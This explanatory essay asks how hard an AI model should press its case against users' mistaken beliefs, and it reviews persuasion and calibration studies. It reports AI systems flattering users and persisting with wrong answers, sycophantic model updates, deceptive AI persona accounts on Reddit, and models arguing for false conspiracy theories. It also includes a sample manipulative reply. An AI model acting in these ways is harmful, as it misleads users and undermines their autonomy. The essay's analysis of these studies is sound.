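# Should an AI hold back persuasion even when it is confident it is right?

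## The question, three users and five possible responses

Hundreds of millions of people each week use AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. Many of these people hold a mistaken belief about something they bring up, and the assistant often has good evidence against it. How the assistant should respond used to be mainly a question of accuracy. It is now also a question of influence, because AI systems instructed to persuade change more minds than expert human persuaders do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI.

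An AI's ability to persuade could help people quit smoking or stop believing a harmful conspiracy theory, but it could also help a swindler or a politician. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, lists uses of both kinds and doubts that either will matter as much as some people expect, partly because a persuader must first get someone's attention. However, an assistant already has the user's attention during a conversation.

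In the hard case, an honest assistant is confident that the user is wrong, the user would be better off with a true belief, and a determined effort to persuade them would probably work. How hard should the assistant try?

### Three users

The flat-Earth user believes that the Earth is flat and says so. The Earth's shape is as settled as any factual question, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, uses it as the standard example of a settled question. Being wrong about it makes very little practical difference to this user, who can still hold a job, catch flights and raise children. The answer doesn't depend on anybody's values, though distrust of scientists may have a lot to do with why the user doubts it.

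The blood-pressure user plans to replace a prescribed drug that lowers blood pressure with a supplement, and asks only for a diet plan to go with the change. A mistake could lead to a stroke. The assistant has strong general evidence that the supplement will not control blood pressure as the drug does, but it doesn't know this patient's readings, side effects or what the doctor has already said. The choice also depends on values, because it is partly up to the patient how much risk to accept to avoid taking daily tablets. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's rules, asks for special care over alternative medicine and also for respect towards risky choices that people make about their own lives, and this user's plan involves both.

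The rent-cap user believes that a legal cap will lower rents, and wants help with a letter to a newspaper arguing for one. Whether that belief is mistaken depends on whose rents it is about. Canada's national housing agency, CMHC, reviewed 49 academic articles and found that controls slow the growth of rents in the homes they cover, while rents in other homes rise faster and the stock of rental housing tends to shrink. Kholodilin (2024) reviewed 206 works in *Rent Control*, which a free-market think tank published, and writes that in theory people who already have a controlled home gain, while newcomers often end up in more expensive uncontrolled housing or lower-quality controlled housing. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reports that in Kholodilin's survey of the research, 12 of 16 studies found that controls reduced the supply of housing and 11 of 16 found that they reduced new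 building.

That is a clear lean, but it is weaker than the case against a flat Earth. Economists are still divided over rent control, as The Regulatory Review noted in *What to Do When the Rent is Too High?* (2025). Some of the evidence is also hard to interpret. *How Rent-Control Intensity Relates to Tenant Outcomes in California Cities, 2010–2019* found that stricter controls were associated with higher median rents in two of three statistical models, but the correlation may come from landlords resetting the rent when a tenant leaves, or from changes in who lives in those cities. An assistant could reasonably be confident that "a cap will lower rents" is too simple without having a confident view on whether a cap is good policy. Someone who cares most about keeping current tenants in their homes might accept every finding above and still want a cap.

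The letter request is more complicated than the other two conversations because the user wants the assistant to help persuade other people, the newspaper's readers, of a claim that the assistant thinks is half right.

### Five steps of influence

An assistant's responses to a mistaken user range from not mentioning the mistake to campaigning to change the user's mind. The five responses below are ordered by how much of its persuasive ability the assistant uses. Each comes with a sample reply to the blood-pressure user, who has written that they will stop their tablets and start the supplement on Monday, and has asked for a seven-day menu.

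1. Say nothing about the mistake. "Here is a seven-day plan, low in salt, with plenty of vegetables, beans and fish. Monday: porridge with berries, lentil soup, baked salmon."

2. State the disagreement once, with its main reason. "Your plan is below. I think stopping the tablets is a mistake: I know of no supplement with comparable evidence behind it, and high blood pressure does damage without symptoms. Please speak to your doctor before Monday."

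3. Lay out the evidence in full when asked. The user has read the reply at step 2 and wants to know why. "Trials of blood-pressure drugs counted strokes and heart attacks, and the people taking the drugs had fewer. Supplement trials are mostly short and look at the pressure reading alone, where a few products show a small drop. Your own readings matter here, and so do side effects. If the tablets make you feel ill, that is a good reason to ask about a different drug."

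4. Argue unasked, and return to the point. The user has said that the decision is final. "Understood, but you haven't answered what I said about strokes. Tuesday: eggs, bean salad, chicken. Before we get to Wednesday, would you look at the trial results? I really don't think this plan is safe."

5. Choose and pace arguments for their effect on this person. The user mentioned earlier that a parent had a stroke at 61 and that a daughter is getting married in June. "Let's leave the tablets aside and get the menu right. Is this the diet you want to be on for the wedding? You'll want to be well for that. How old was your father when he had his stroke?"

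Nothing in the last reply is false. The assistant has left out the trial results because this user distrusts statistics, opened with an easy question to get the user agreeing, and saved the father's stroke for when it will have the most effect. Step 5 differs from step 4 in how the assistant chooses what to say. At step 4 it repeats the points it considers the strongest evidence, while at step 5 it picks whatever it predicts will persuade this particular user. Both approaches can lead to the same point, since a father's stroke is also a medical fact that bears on his child's own risk.

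Steps 3 and 4 differ in who decides what the conversation is about. A full answer to a question may be ten times as long as a nagging aside, and may well change the user's belief more, since AI is persuasive in large part because of how much information it supplies. The steps are therefore ordered by what the assistant does, which corresponds only loosely to how far the user's belief shifts.

The user can hardly ask for the evidence without knowing that there is a disagreement. An assistant that keeps quiet at step 1 therefore also prevents step 3 in practice, and a user who asked only for a menu will not notice.

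The same scale fits the other two conversations with small changes. A flat-Earth user who says "prove me wrong" has invited the AI to go straight to step 3. With the rent-cap user, step 1 is to write the letter and add nothing, step 2 is to write it and add a note that newcomers may end up paying more, and step 4 is to reopen the argument with every draft. Writing a deliberately weak letter and passing it off as a best effort falls outside the scale because it is deception, whether or not rent caps are a good policy.

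### Terms

The *persuasive edge* is how much further an AI moves people's beliefs than a human persuader does on the same task. *Epistemic restraint* ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief) is stating what one believes and why, without using one's full power to persuade the other person. An assistant at step 1 stays silent, so it is not showing epistemic restraint, even if it looks modest, because it doesn't state what it believes.

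*Rational persuasion* changes a belief by offering relevant facts and sound reasoning that the person can inspect and reject, while *manipulation* does so by exploiting biases, misrepresenting facts or otherwise bypassing the person's reasoning. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction but concedes that it is hard to maintain in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. The question about the father's stroke is a similar mixture. The paper also notes that rational persuasion can do harm when a fact is missing. Sound reasons may convince someone to feed a child a nutritious meal when nobody knows that the child is allergic to it. An assistant that has never seen the patient's records could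 make the same kind of error.

*Epistemic autonomy* is a person's ability and standing to form beliefs by their own reasoning. Manipulation damages the ability, at least for the moment. Someone who lectures unasked may leave the ability intact but still disregard the standing, by treating the listener's own conclusion as if it did not count. *Paternalism* is interfering with a person, without their consent, for their own good, as when a relative hides someone's cigarettes. *Epistemic paternalism* is interfering with a person's inquiry, without their consent, so that they end up with better beliefs. An assistant would clearly be doing this if it searched the web for the blood-pressure user and quietly dropped every page that praised the supplement. It is much less obvious whether merely arguing with someone can count as interference.

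*Calibration* is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant is well calibrated, nine in ten of the claims it holds with 90% confidence should be true. *False balance* is presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one, for instance by telling the flat-Earth user that opinions differ.

### How an assistant is trained

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, a large neural network learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* says includes public web pages, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. The resulting model can continue a document but does not yet work well as an assistant. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*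 (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Some ratings come from people, such as the paid workers who choose between answers for Anthropic. Others measure how well an answer follows a *model specification*, a document the developer publishes on how its models should behave. Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, both to produce example text and to rank responses, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

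OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that production models do not yet fully match the specification, partly because training can teach behaviour that nobody intended. The best-known example is *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user against the evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals for one of its models, among other changes. The new version validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company concluded that the changes together had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The same training process shapes how an assistant responds to mistaken users, so its behaviour with them depends heavily on what raters like.

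### Where to stop

The dispute is over how far up the five steps an assistant should go. OpenAI's rules let the assistant tell a user that a theory has no factual support but not try to persuade the user of it, unless the user asks for an argument. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, objected to an earlier version of that rule: "If information changes someone's mind, that is a feature." Taken literally, the remark defends steps 2 and 3, which consist of information, but not the nagging of step 4. An assistant told not to persuade may also keep persuading without admitting it. OpenAI's model answer to a question about whether fentanyl is bad was, in Mowshowitz's view, accurate but disingenuous, because it was a long-winded way of telling the user to stop taking the drug without saying so.

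People also disagree about whether greater confidence should move the stopping point. One could argue that an assistant that is 99% sure can press harder than one that is 70% sure, because it has less reason to fear talking someone out of a truth. Or one could argue that confidence should change only the wording. The assistant would then tell the flat-Earth user "this is certain" and the rent-cap user "most studies point the other way", but it would stop at the same step with both.

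The question is hard to settle by confidence alone. If the assistant pressed hardest where it was most certain, it would focus on the flat-Earth user, who has the least to gain from giving in. Going by the stakes would put the blood-pressure user first, but there the assistant is sure about the drug and knows little about the patient. With the rent-cap user, it would first have to work out which part of the belief it is sure of.

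## How far AI out-persuades people, and when it does not

How much restraint matters depends on how persuasive AI is, and people use "persuasive" to mean at least three different things. *Ability* is how far an AI moves people's beliefs when instructed to persuade them. *Readiness* is how often it argues for a view unasked. *Effect in ordinary use* is how much people's beliefs shift when they talk to a chatbot about whatever they like, week after week. An AI can score high on one of these and low on another, and research published in 2026 suggests that current systems do.

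### Ability

The best measurements of persuasive ability come from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. They preregistered all four, committing to a design and an analysis before collecting any data, which makes it harder to search the data for a striking result afterwards.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a partner whose job was to raise that rating, and then rated the policy again. The partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not say which. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. Because ratings can drift even when nobody argues, a control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The figures below are the changes in rating beyond the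 control group's.

By this measure AI moved people about 13 points. All five groups of human persuaders moved them less:

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
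| Elite debaters | 56 | Chose the topics; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same, plus about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to make the human side strong. The tournament began with 1,154 contestants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international championship, and four had been world champions. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and displayed what the AI would have said at any point. The coached debaters improved on their own earlier results by about one point, which could easily be chance. The most persuasive individual in the first two experiments was still 4 points below the AI average.

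Among people who began by opposing the policy, AI won over 48%, while the human groups won over 24% to 34%. AI's lead was also somewhat larger with participants who knew less about the issue. The users this question concerns, those with mistaken beliefs, will often both disagree with the assistant and lack information, so AI's advantage may well be larger than average with them.

In the fourth experiment, the aim was to get people to act. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a UK firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, argues that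 the paper oversells this result, because people may treat fractions of a pound quite differently from a real donation. That seems a fair objection, since participants had at most £1 to give.

Most of the effect also wears off. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A similar check on donations after about four and a half months found no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

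How much this fading matters depends on how long the user needs to hold the belief. For a vote or a donation, the belief only has to last until they act. The blood-pressure user would have to take a tablet every day for years, and if an assistant wore them down on Sunday night, the effect might be gone by the summer. This is an extrapolation from opinions about policy, though, and people may hold a medical belief longer if a doctor later confirms it.

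These experiments also didn't compare AI with doctors. Every human persuader was a stranger communicating by text, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts.

### Where the persuasive edge comes from

The AI persuaders wrote 294 words per reply on average, almost instantly. Elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether these differences explained the results, the researchers made some of the AI persuaders write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. With those limits, the AI's lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

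The factual claims in the AI's extra words seem to matter more than the number of words. At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI made no detectable difference. Participants rated the slowed version lower mainly on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well they felt understood fell only about half as much.

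The slowing test changed length and speed together, so it cannot separate their effects, and nobody yet knows why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person cares about. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. That would undermine the hope that a fact-filled reply is automatically rational persuasion, especially since participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

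Other work also suggests that AI persuades partly by saying more. *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a University of British Columbia interview, describes an experiment in which GPT-4, an older model, wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. The AI also offered practical help, such as naming vegan brands to buy. The humans were better at asking questions. Simon describes an earlier study with more than 42,000 participants and 19 language models, in which packing answers with facts made them more persuasive, while adapting them to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference.

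These results complicate the five steps of influence. Most people would object to the reply at step 5, about the father's stroke and the daughter's wedding, but most of the measured persuasive power comes from long, factual replies, which an assistant properly gives at step 3 when a user asks for the evidence. A developer could therefore ban tailored arguments and still leave much of the persuasive advantage. Limiting the length of replies could remove more of it, but would give a worse answer to a user who wanted the trial results. Tailoring may also be more powerful than these results suggest, because an assistant that remembers months of a user's conversations has much more to work with than one that knows only their age and politics.

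How persuasive an AI is also depends on how the listener behaves. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to a person, but everyone was talking to a language model instructed to argue against their position. Those who thought it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI can't be persuaded. Many people described its opinions as fixed in advance, so they saw little point in objecting.

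Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI, so the effect Tomaino describes could add to the advantage they measured. Users of ChatGPT or Claude always know they are talking to an AI. On the other hand, few people care much about the best time of day to exercise, and they might argue back much harder about politics or their own health.

If the effect holds up for subjects like these, it weakens one of the protections in the definition of rational persuasion. Someone who could reject an argument but doesn't think it's worth replying is not testing the argument very hard. An assistant might reduce the problem by showing that it can change its mind, for instance by conceding when the user makes a good point.

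### Readiness

An AI that can out-argue a debating champion when told to may still not try to persuade users without being asked. Researchers studying unprompted persuasion report very different figures, largely because they count different things.

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations between a user and one of five AI models, starting from questions people had posted on Reddit. They instructed the AI to be persuasive in some conversations but not in others. Another model searched the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. When the AI had no instruction to persuade, 7,654 of its 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63% of 372 popular human replies to the same posts.

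The techniques behind this result make it less alarming. The most common was "logical appeal", which appeared in 69% of the AI replies and 23% of the human ones. Encouragement was common in conversations about mental health. By this standard, an assistant that recommends a savings account and gives a reason has used persuasion, even though the user came for advice. The audit is better evidence about AI models' style than about their readiness to press a view. It does show that they give reasons by default, in conversations where many people would just say what they think or tell a story about themselves. Much of AI's persuasive advantage comes from supplying information, so some of that advantage is probably present even in replies that nobody intended to be persuasive.

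In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to that of a mistaken user. They measured how often Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, tried to persuade, not whether it succeeded. For each of 600 claims, they simulated a user who doubted the claim, gave the model no instruction to persuade, and checked whether its first reply argued for the claim. The model argued for 91% of harmless factual claims, 78% of controversial ones, 59% of harmless opinions, about a quarter of conspiracy theories, and none of the plainly harmful claims.

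The cases behind the 91% are close to the flat-Earth conversation, and that rate is hard to object to. If a user doubts an established fact, telling them that they are wrong and why is only step 2, and the researchers' definition of an attempt to persuade is broad enough to include that. The 78% for controversial claims looks more worrying, although in the paper's printed examples the model mostly sets out more than one perspective. Extra training on harmless persuasive essays raised the rate for conspiracy theories to 59%, so the rates also depend on training. Larger and newer assistants may behave quite differently from this small model.

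The best example of a model holding firmly to its position comes from an office task. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users — and how to fight back* reports a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues in which 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, and the 72 may be those who tried to check the model's answers.

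Nobody had asked GPT-4 to persuade anyone, but when the consultants questioned a recommendation, it replied with more supporting statistics. When they pushed further, it apologised, praised them and assured them of its effort, but kept to its conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them.

An assistant that gave way whenever a user pushed would be sycophantic and useless to anyone checking its work, so standing by an answer under pressure is not a fault in itself. GPT-4 went wrong here because it kept trying to persuade users of its answer even when the answer was wrong, and it responded to requests for checking with flattery. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and developers have since changed a great deal about how they train assistants. None of these studies measures how often a current assistant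 returns to a point after the user has closed the subject, which is step 4.

### Effect in ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for a chance to persuade. They built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups.

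For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a policy of paying everyone a regular, unconditional sum. The assistant was supposed to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. The other two groups had the same assistant without those instructions. At the end, one of these groups, of 632 people, had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, much like those in earlier experiments.

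Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved people's support by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations). The single open conversation moved it by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations), about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a referendum. Stealth persuasion would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is within the range of chance, and the open conversation by 21 points.

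One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of it, even though the researchers had chosen it because it connects with work, taxes and money. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered the subject.

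But the rarity of the arguments only partly explains the small effect. Adjusting for who had actually received an argument only doubled the estimated effect, to 0.068. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. If persuasion depends on the amount of information, as the slowing test suggests, one or two sentences in an answer about something else should have little effect.

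The two groups also differed in timing, which makes the tenfold gap look a little larger than it should. People in the open conversation answered the questions immediately afterwards, while many in the stealth group had weeks to forget what they had read. Among people for whom the subject had a chance to come up in the last 24 hours, the stealth effect was about 0.1, still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. The researchers warn against reading this figure as strictly causal because they selected these people by their behaviour during the experiment.

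The stealth group was slightly more likely than the others to say that the assistant seemed biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages. A company whose assistant argued harder would presumably persuade users more but also lose more customers.

The experiment covers one issue, on which few Americans have firm views, and Velez and colleagues expect opinions to move even less on a more divisive one. They also say that a determined company might persuade people more effectively, since their instructions were deliberately mild and they did not train a model specially for persuasion. The participants were paid and knew the study might expose them to persuasive material.

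In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from public events. US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet their Democratic opponents in key races outperformed the polls by about four points. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those targeted replied. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models covered five operations, none of which had reached a meaningful audience. Like Simon, Tadepalli blames the difficulty of getting people's attention, which participants in experiments give voluntarily.

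The advertising evidence is weak because a campaign video is not a conversation, even if AI made it, and polls can be wrong for many reasons unrelated to AI. The text messages are a better test because they involve the same sort of exchange as the experiments, and most of those attempts failed before any persuasion began. Linch also gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the laboratory results, and guesses that AI persuasion in a broad sense is somewhere between an average person's and an average professional's. This is compatible with AI winning a 14-minute text debate, since Linch's broad sense includes building relationships, capturing attention and shaping the views of whole populations.

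AI has out-persuaded people outside a laboratory in at least one case. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post replies on a Reddit forum whose members invite others to change their views. By Linch's account, it was more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users. Part of that success may have come from lying, which an honest assistant couldn't do, because the accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. But the result also fits Tadepalli's explanation, because the forum's members, unlike the recipients of the text campaign, had come to hear arguments.

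### What the case for restraint depends on

The results from ordinary use are quite reassuring about the risk of assistants slipping politics into requests for recipes. They are less reassuring about the flat-Earth, blood-pressure and rent-cap users, who all raised the subject themselves. The stealth assistant had few chances to persuade and only a sentence or two each time, while an assistant talking to these users can discuss the subject at length throughout the conversation.

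A smaller test within the same field experiment is closer to their situation. Before the main part began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed to give some of them a more positive view of social media and others a balanced one. The positive version moved people by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later. This is nearly half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, though the comparison is rough because the topic and questions were different. In this test, users brought up the subject at the researchers' request, and the assistant slanted its answers.

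The case for restraint therefore depends mainly on how persuasive an AI can be once the user has raised the subject. Such conversations can matter even if they are a small share of the total. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that politics, public policy and social issues came up in about 6% of US conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026. Effects in ordinary use matter for how much harm or good an assistant does across a population, but they don't determine what it should do once a user has said that the Earth is flat.

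An assistant's readiness to press its case also matters practically, because it determines how much a rule against pressing will change. The rule will change very little for an assistant that already states its disagreement once and then gets on with the task. If an assistant instead behaves like GPT-4 did with the consultants, its developer will have to train it to stop pressing.

The evidence has a gap that especially affects step 4. Participants in the open conversations had agreed to take part and were paid to stay. A user who has said the decision is final can close the window, get annoyed, or stop mentioning the supplement to the assistant. Pressing that user could have a much smaller effect than the 13 points Hackenburg and colleagues measured, or could backfire.

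Greater persuasive ability increases both the good and the harm an assistant can do, so it is also not an argument for restraint by itself. An assistant that can change the minds of almost half the people who disagree with it could prevent strokes by pressing patients to keep taking their blood-pressure tablets. It could equally persuade a patient to resume a drug they wanted to stop because of its side effects.

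## What being confident does and does not justify

The obvious way to get the benefits of a persuasive assistant without the harm is to let it press its case only when it is confident. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The AI is confident that the user is wrong.
2. When the AI is confident, it is usually right.
3. The user would be better off with a true belief.
4. Therefore the AI should use its full persuasive power to change the user's mind.

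People often reason this way about each other. A pharmacist who is sure that two drugs interact dangerously will usually say so more than once. But the pharmacist has a good idea of how often such warnings are right, and it takes some work to establish that for an AI.

### How often AI is right

The best recent evidence for trusting a confident AI comes from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built on existing AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

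A patient who disagreed with such a system would usually be mistaken, but the system had far more information than a chat assistant normally has. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same test, explains that a separate language model held each case file and revealed findings in response to the system's questions and test orders. The blood-pressure user has typed a few sentences and wants a menu. The comparison also used simulated cases and individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and the system still missed about one in six hard cases.

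A model can also score high on average and still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions came in groups of four versions of the same problem, with changed names, layouts or details. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Under a stricter rule, a model answered each version four times and got credit for the group only if all 16 answers were correct. The same five models then averaged 85.8%.

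The stricter score had to be lower, since one error in 16 is enough to fail. The test is also harsher than an ordinary conversation, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On groups without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% by the strict standard. That standard is still relevant for an assistant that thousands of people will ask the same question in thousands of wordings.

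In 8% of the wrong answers in the test, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. This type of failure could easily affect the blood-pressure user. A patient swapping a proven drug for a supplement is a familiar case, and the usual advice is to keep taking the drug. If this user had mentioned that their doctor had already agreed to a month without the tablets, an assistant that overlooked this would argue confidently for the wrong conclusion.

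### Whether stated confidence is reliable

An AI that is right 90% of the time overall could still be a good judge of when to press its case, if its confidence were high when it was right and low when it was wrong. The 2026 research on calibration is mixed.

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability that each answer was right. They scored each model by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and averaging over all the questions, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the one human volunteer's 0.105. But five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Google made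 both Gemini models, so users can't judge how far to trust a model's stated confidence even if they know who developed it.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) shows the same problem from the user's side. Its quiz asked models to read values off charts and state their confidence. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged 98% confidence, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini only 84%. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, averaging 89% confidence and 97% accuracy. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, so the exact figures could shift. Still, a user who saw "98%" from both GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

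Newer models may be getting better at judging how confident to be. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to tell AI-made portraits from photographs. The models released by June 2026 tended to overstate their confidence, while the leading July releases did better. However, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once when the researchers repeated the test with different labelled examples, partly because of ordinary variation between runs.

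The largest gap appeared on a much harder task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average estimate for the 87 valid ones was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. The estimates were still useful for ranking, since it settled 24% of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 7% of the others. Predicting whether you will find a proof is quite different from judging whether a supplement works, so I would not apply these numbers to medical advice. But the pattern fits the other results, in which confidence is informative but the stated probability is often wrong.

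That pattern gives an assistant reason to put more trust in its more confident beliefs. The argument needs a stronger premise, because a rule such as "press the case when more than 95% confident" relies on that percentage being accurate.

It is also unclear what counts as an AI's confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is right, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. A third candidate is tone, which is all that most users see, since few ask for a percentage. DeVilling's *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters prefer fluent and certain answers, so training on their ratings teaches models to sound sure. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated,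 but if it states every answer as fact, it will mislead readers 15 times.

DeVilling relies mostly on older models, and current ones differ in how often they hedge. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, versus 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so Anthropic's higher figure could reflect better self-knowledge or just a more cautious style.

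None of these tests involves a person who disagrees, and disagreement is evidence that the AI may be wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions, a user is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32% of all the questions, made up of 28.5% where the AI is right and 3.5% where the user is right. The AI is therefore right in 89% of their disagreements, compared with 95% of all the questions. If the user is right 90% of the time, as a patient might be about their own side effects, the AI is right in only 68% of disagreements.

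An AI could allow for this by lowering its confidence when a well-informed user objects. To do that, it has to estimate how much the user knows, which it can often find out only by asking. The flat-Earth user's objection should barely change its confidence. How much the blood-pressure user's objection should change it depends on whether the disagreement is about what trials have found or about how the tablets make the user feel.

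### Persuading someone is not evidence of being right

If true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, an AI that is confidently wrong should have trouble convincing users, and pressing its case would mostly change their minds when the AI is right.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with an AI. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. In the first three experiments, automated fact-checking classified 91% of the participants' theories as false, so an AI assigned to argue for a theory was nearly always arguing for a false claim.

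| AI model and instructions | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

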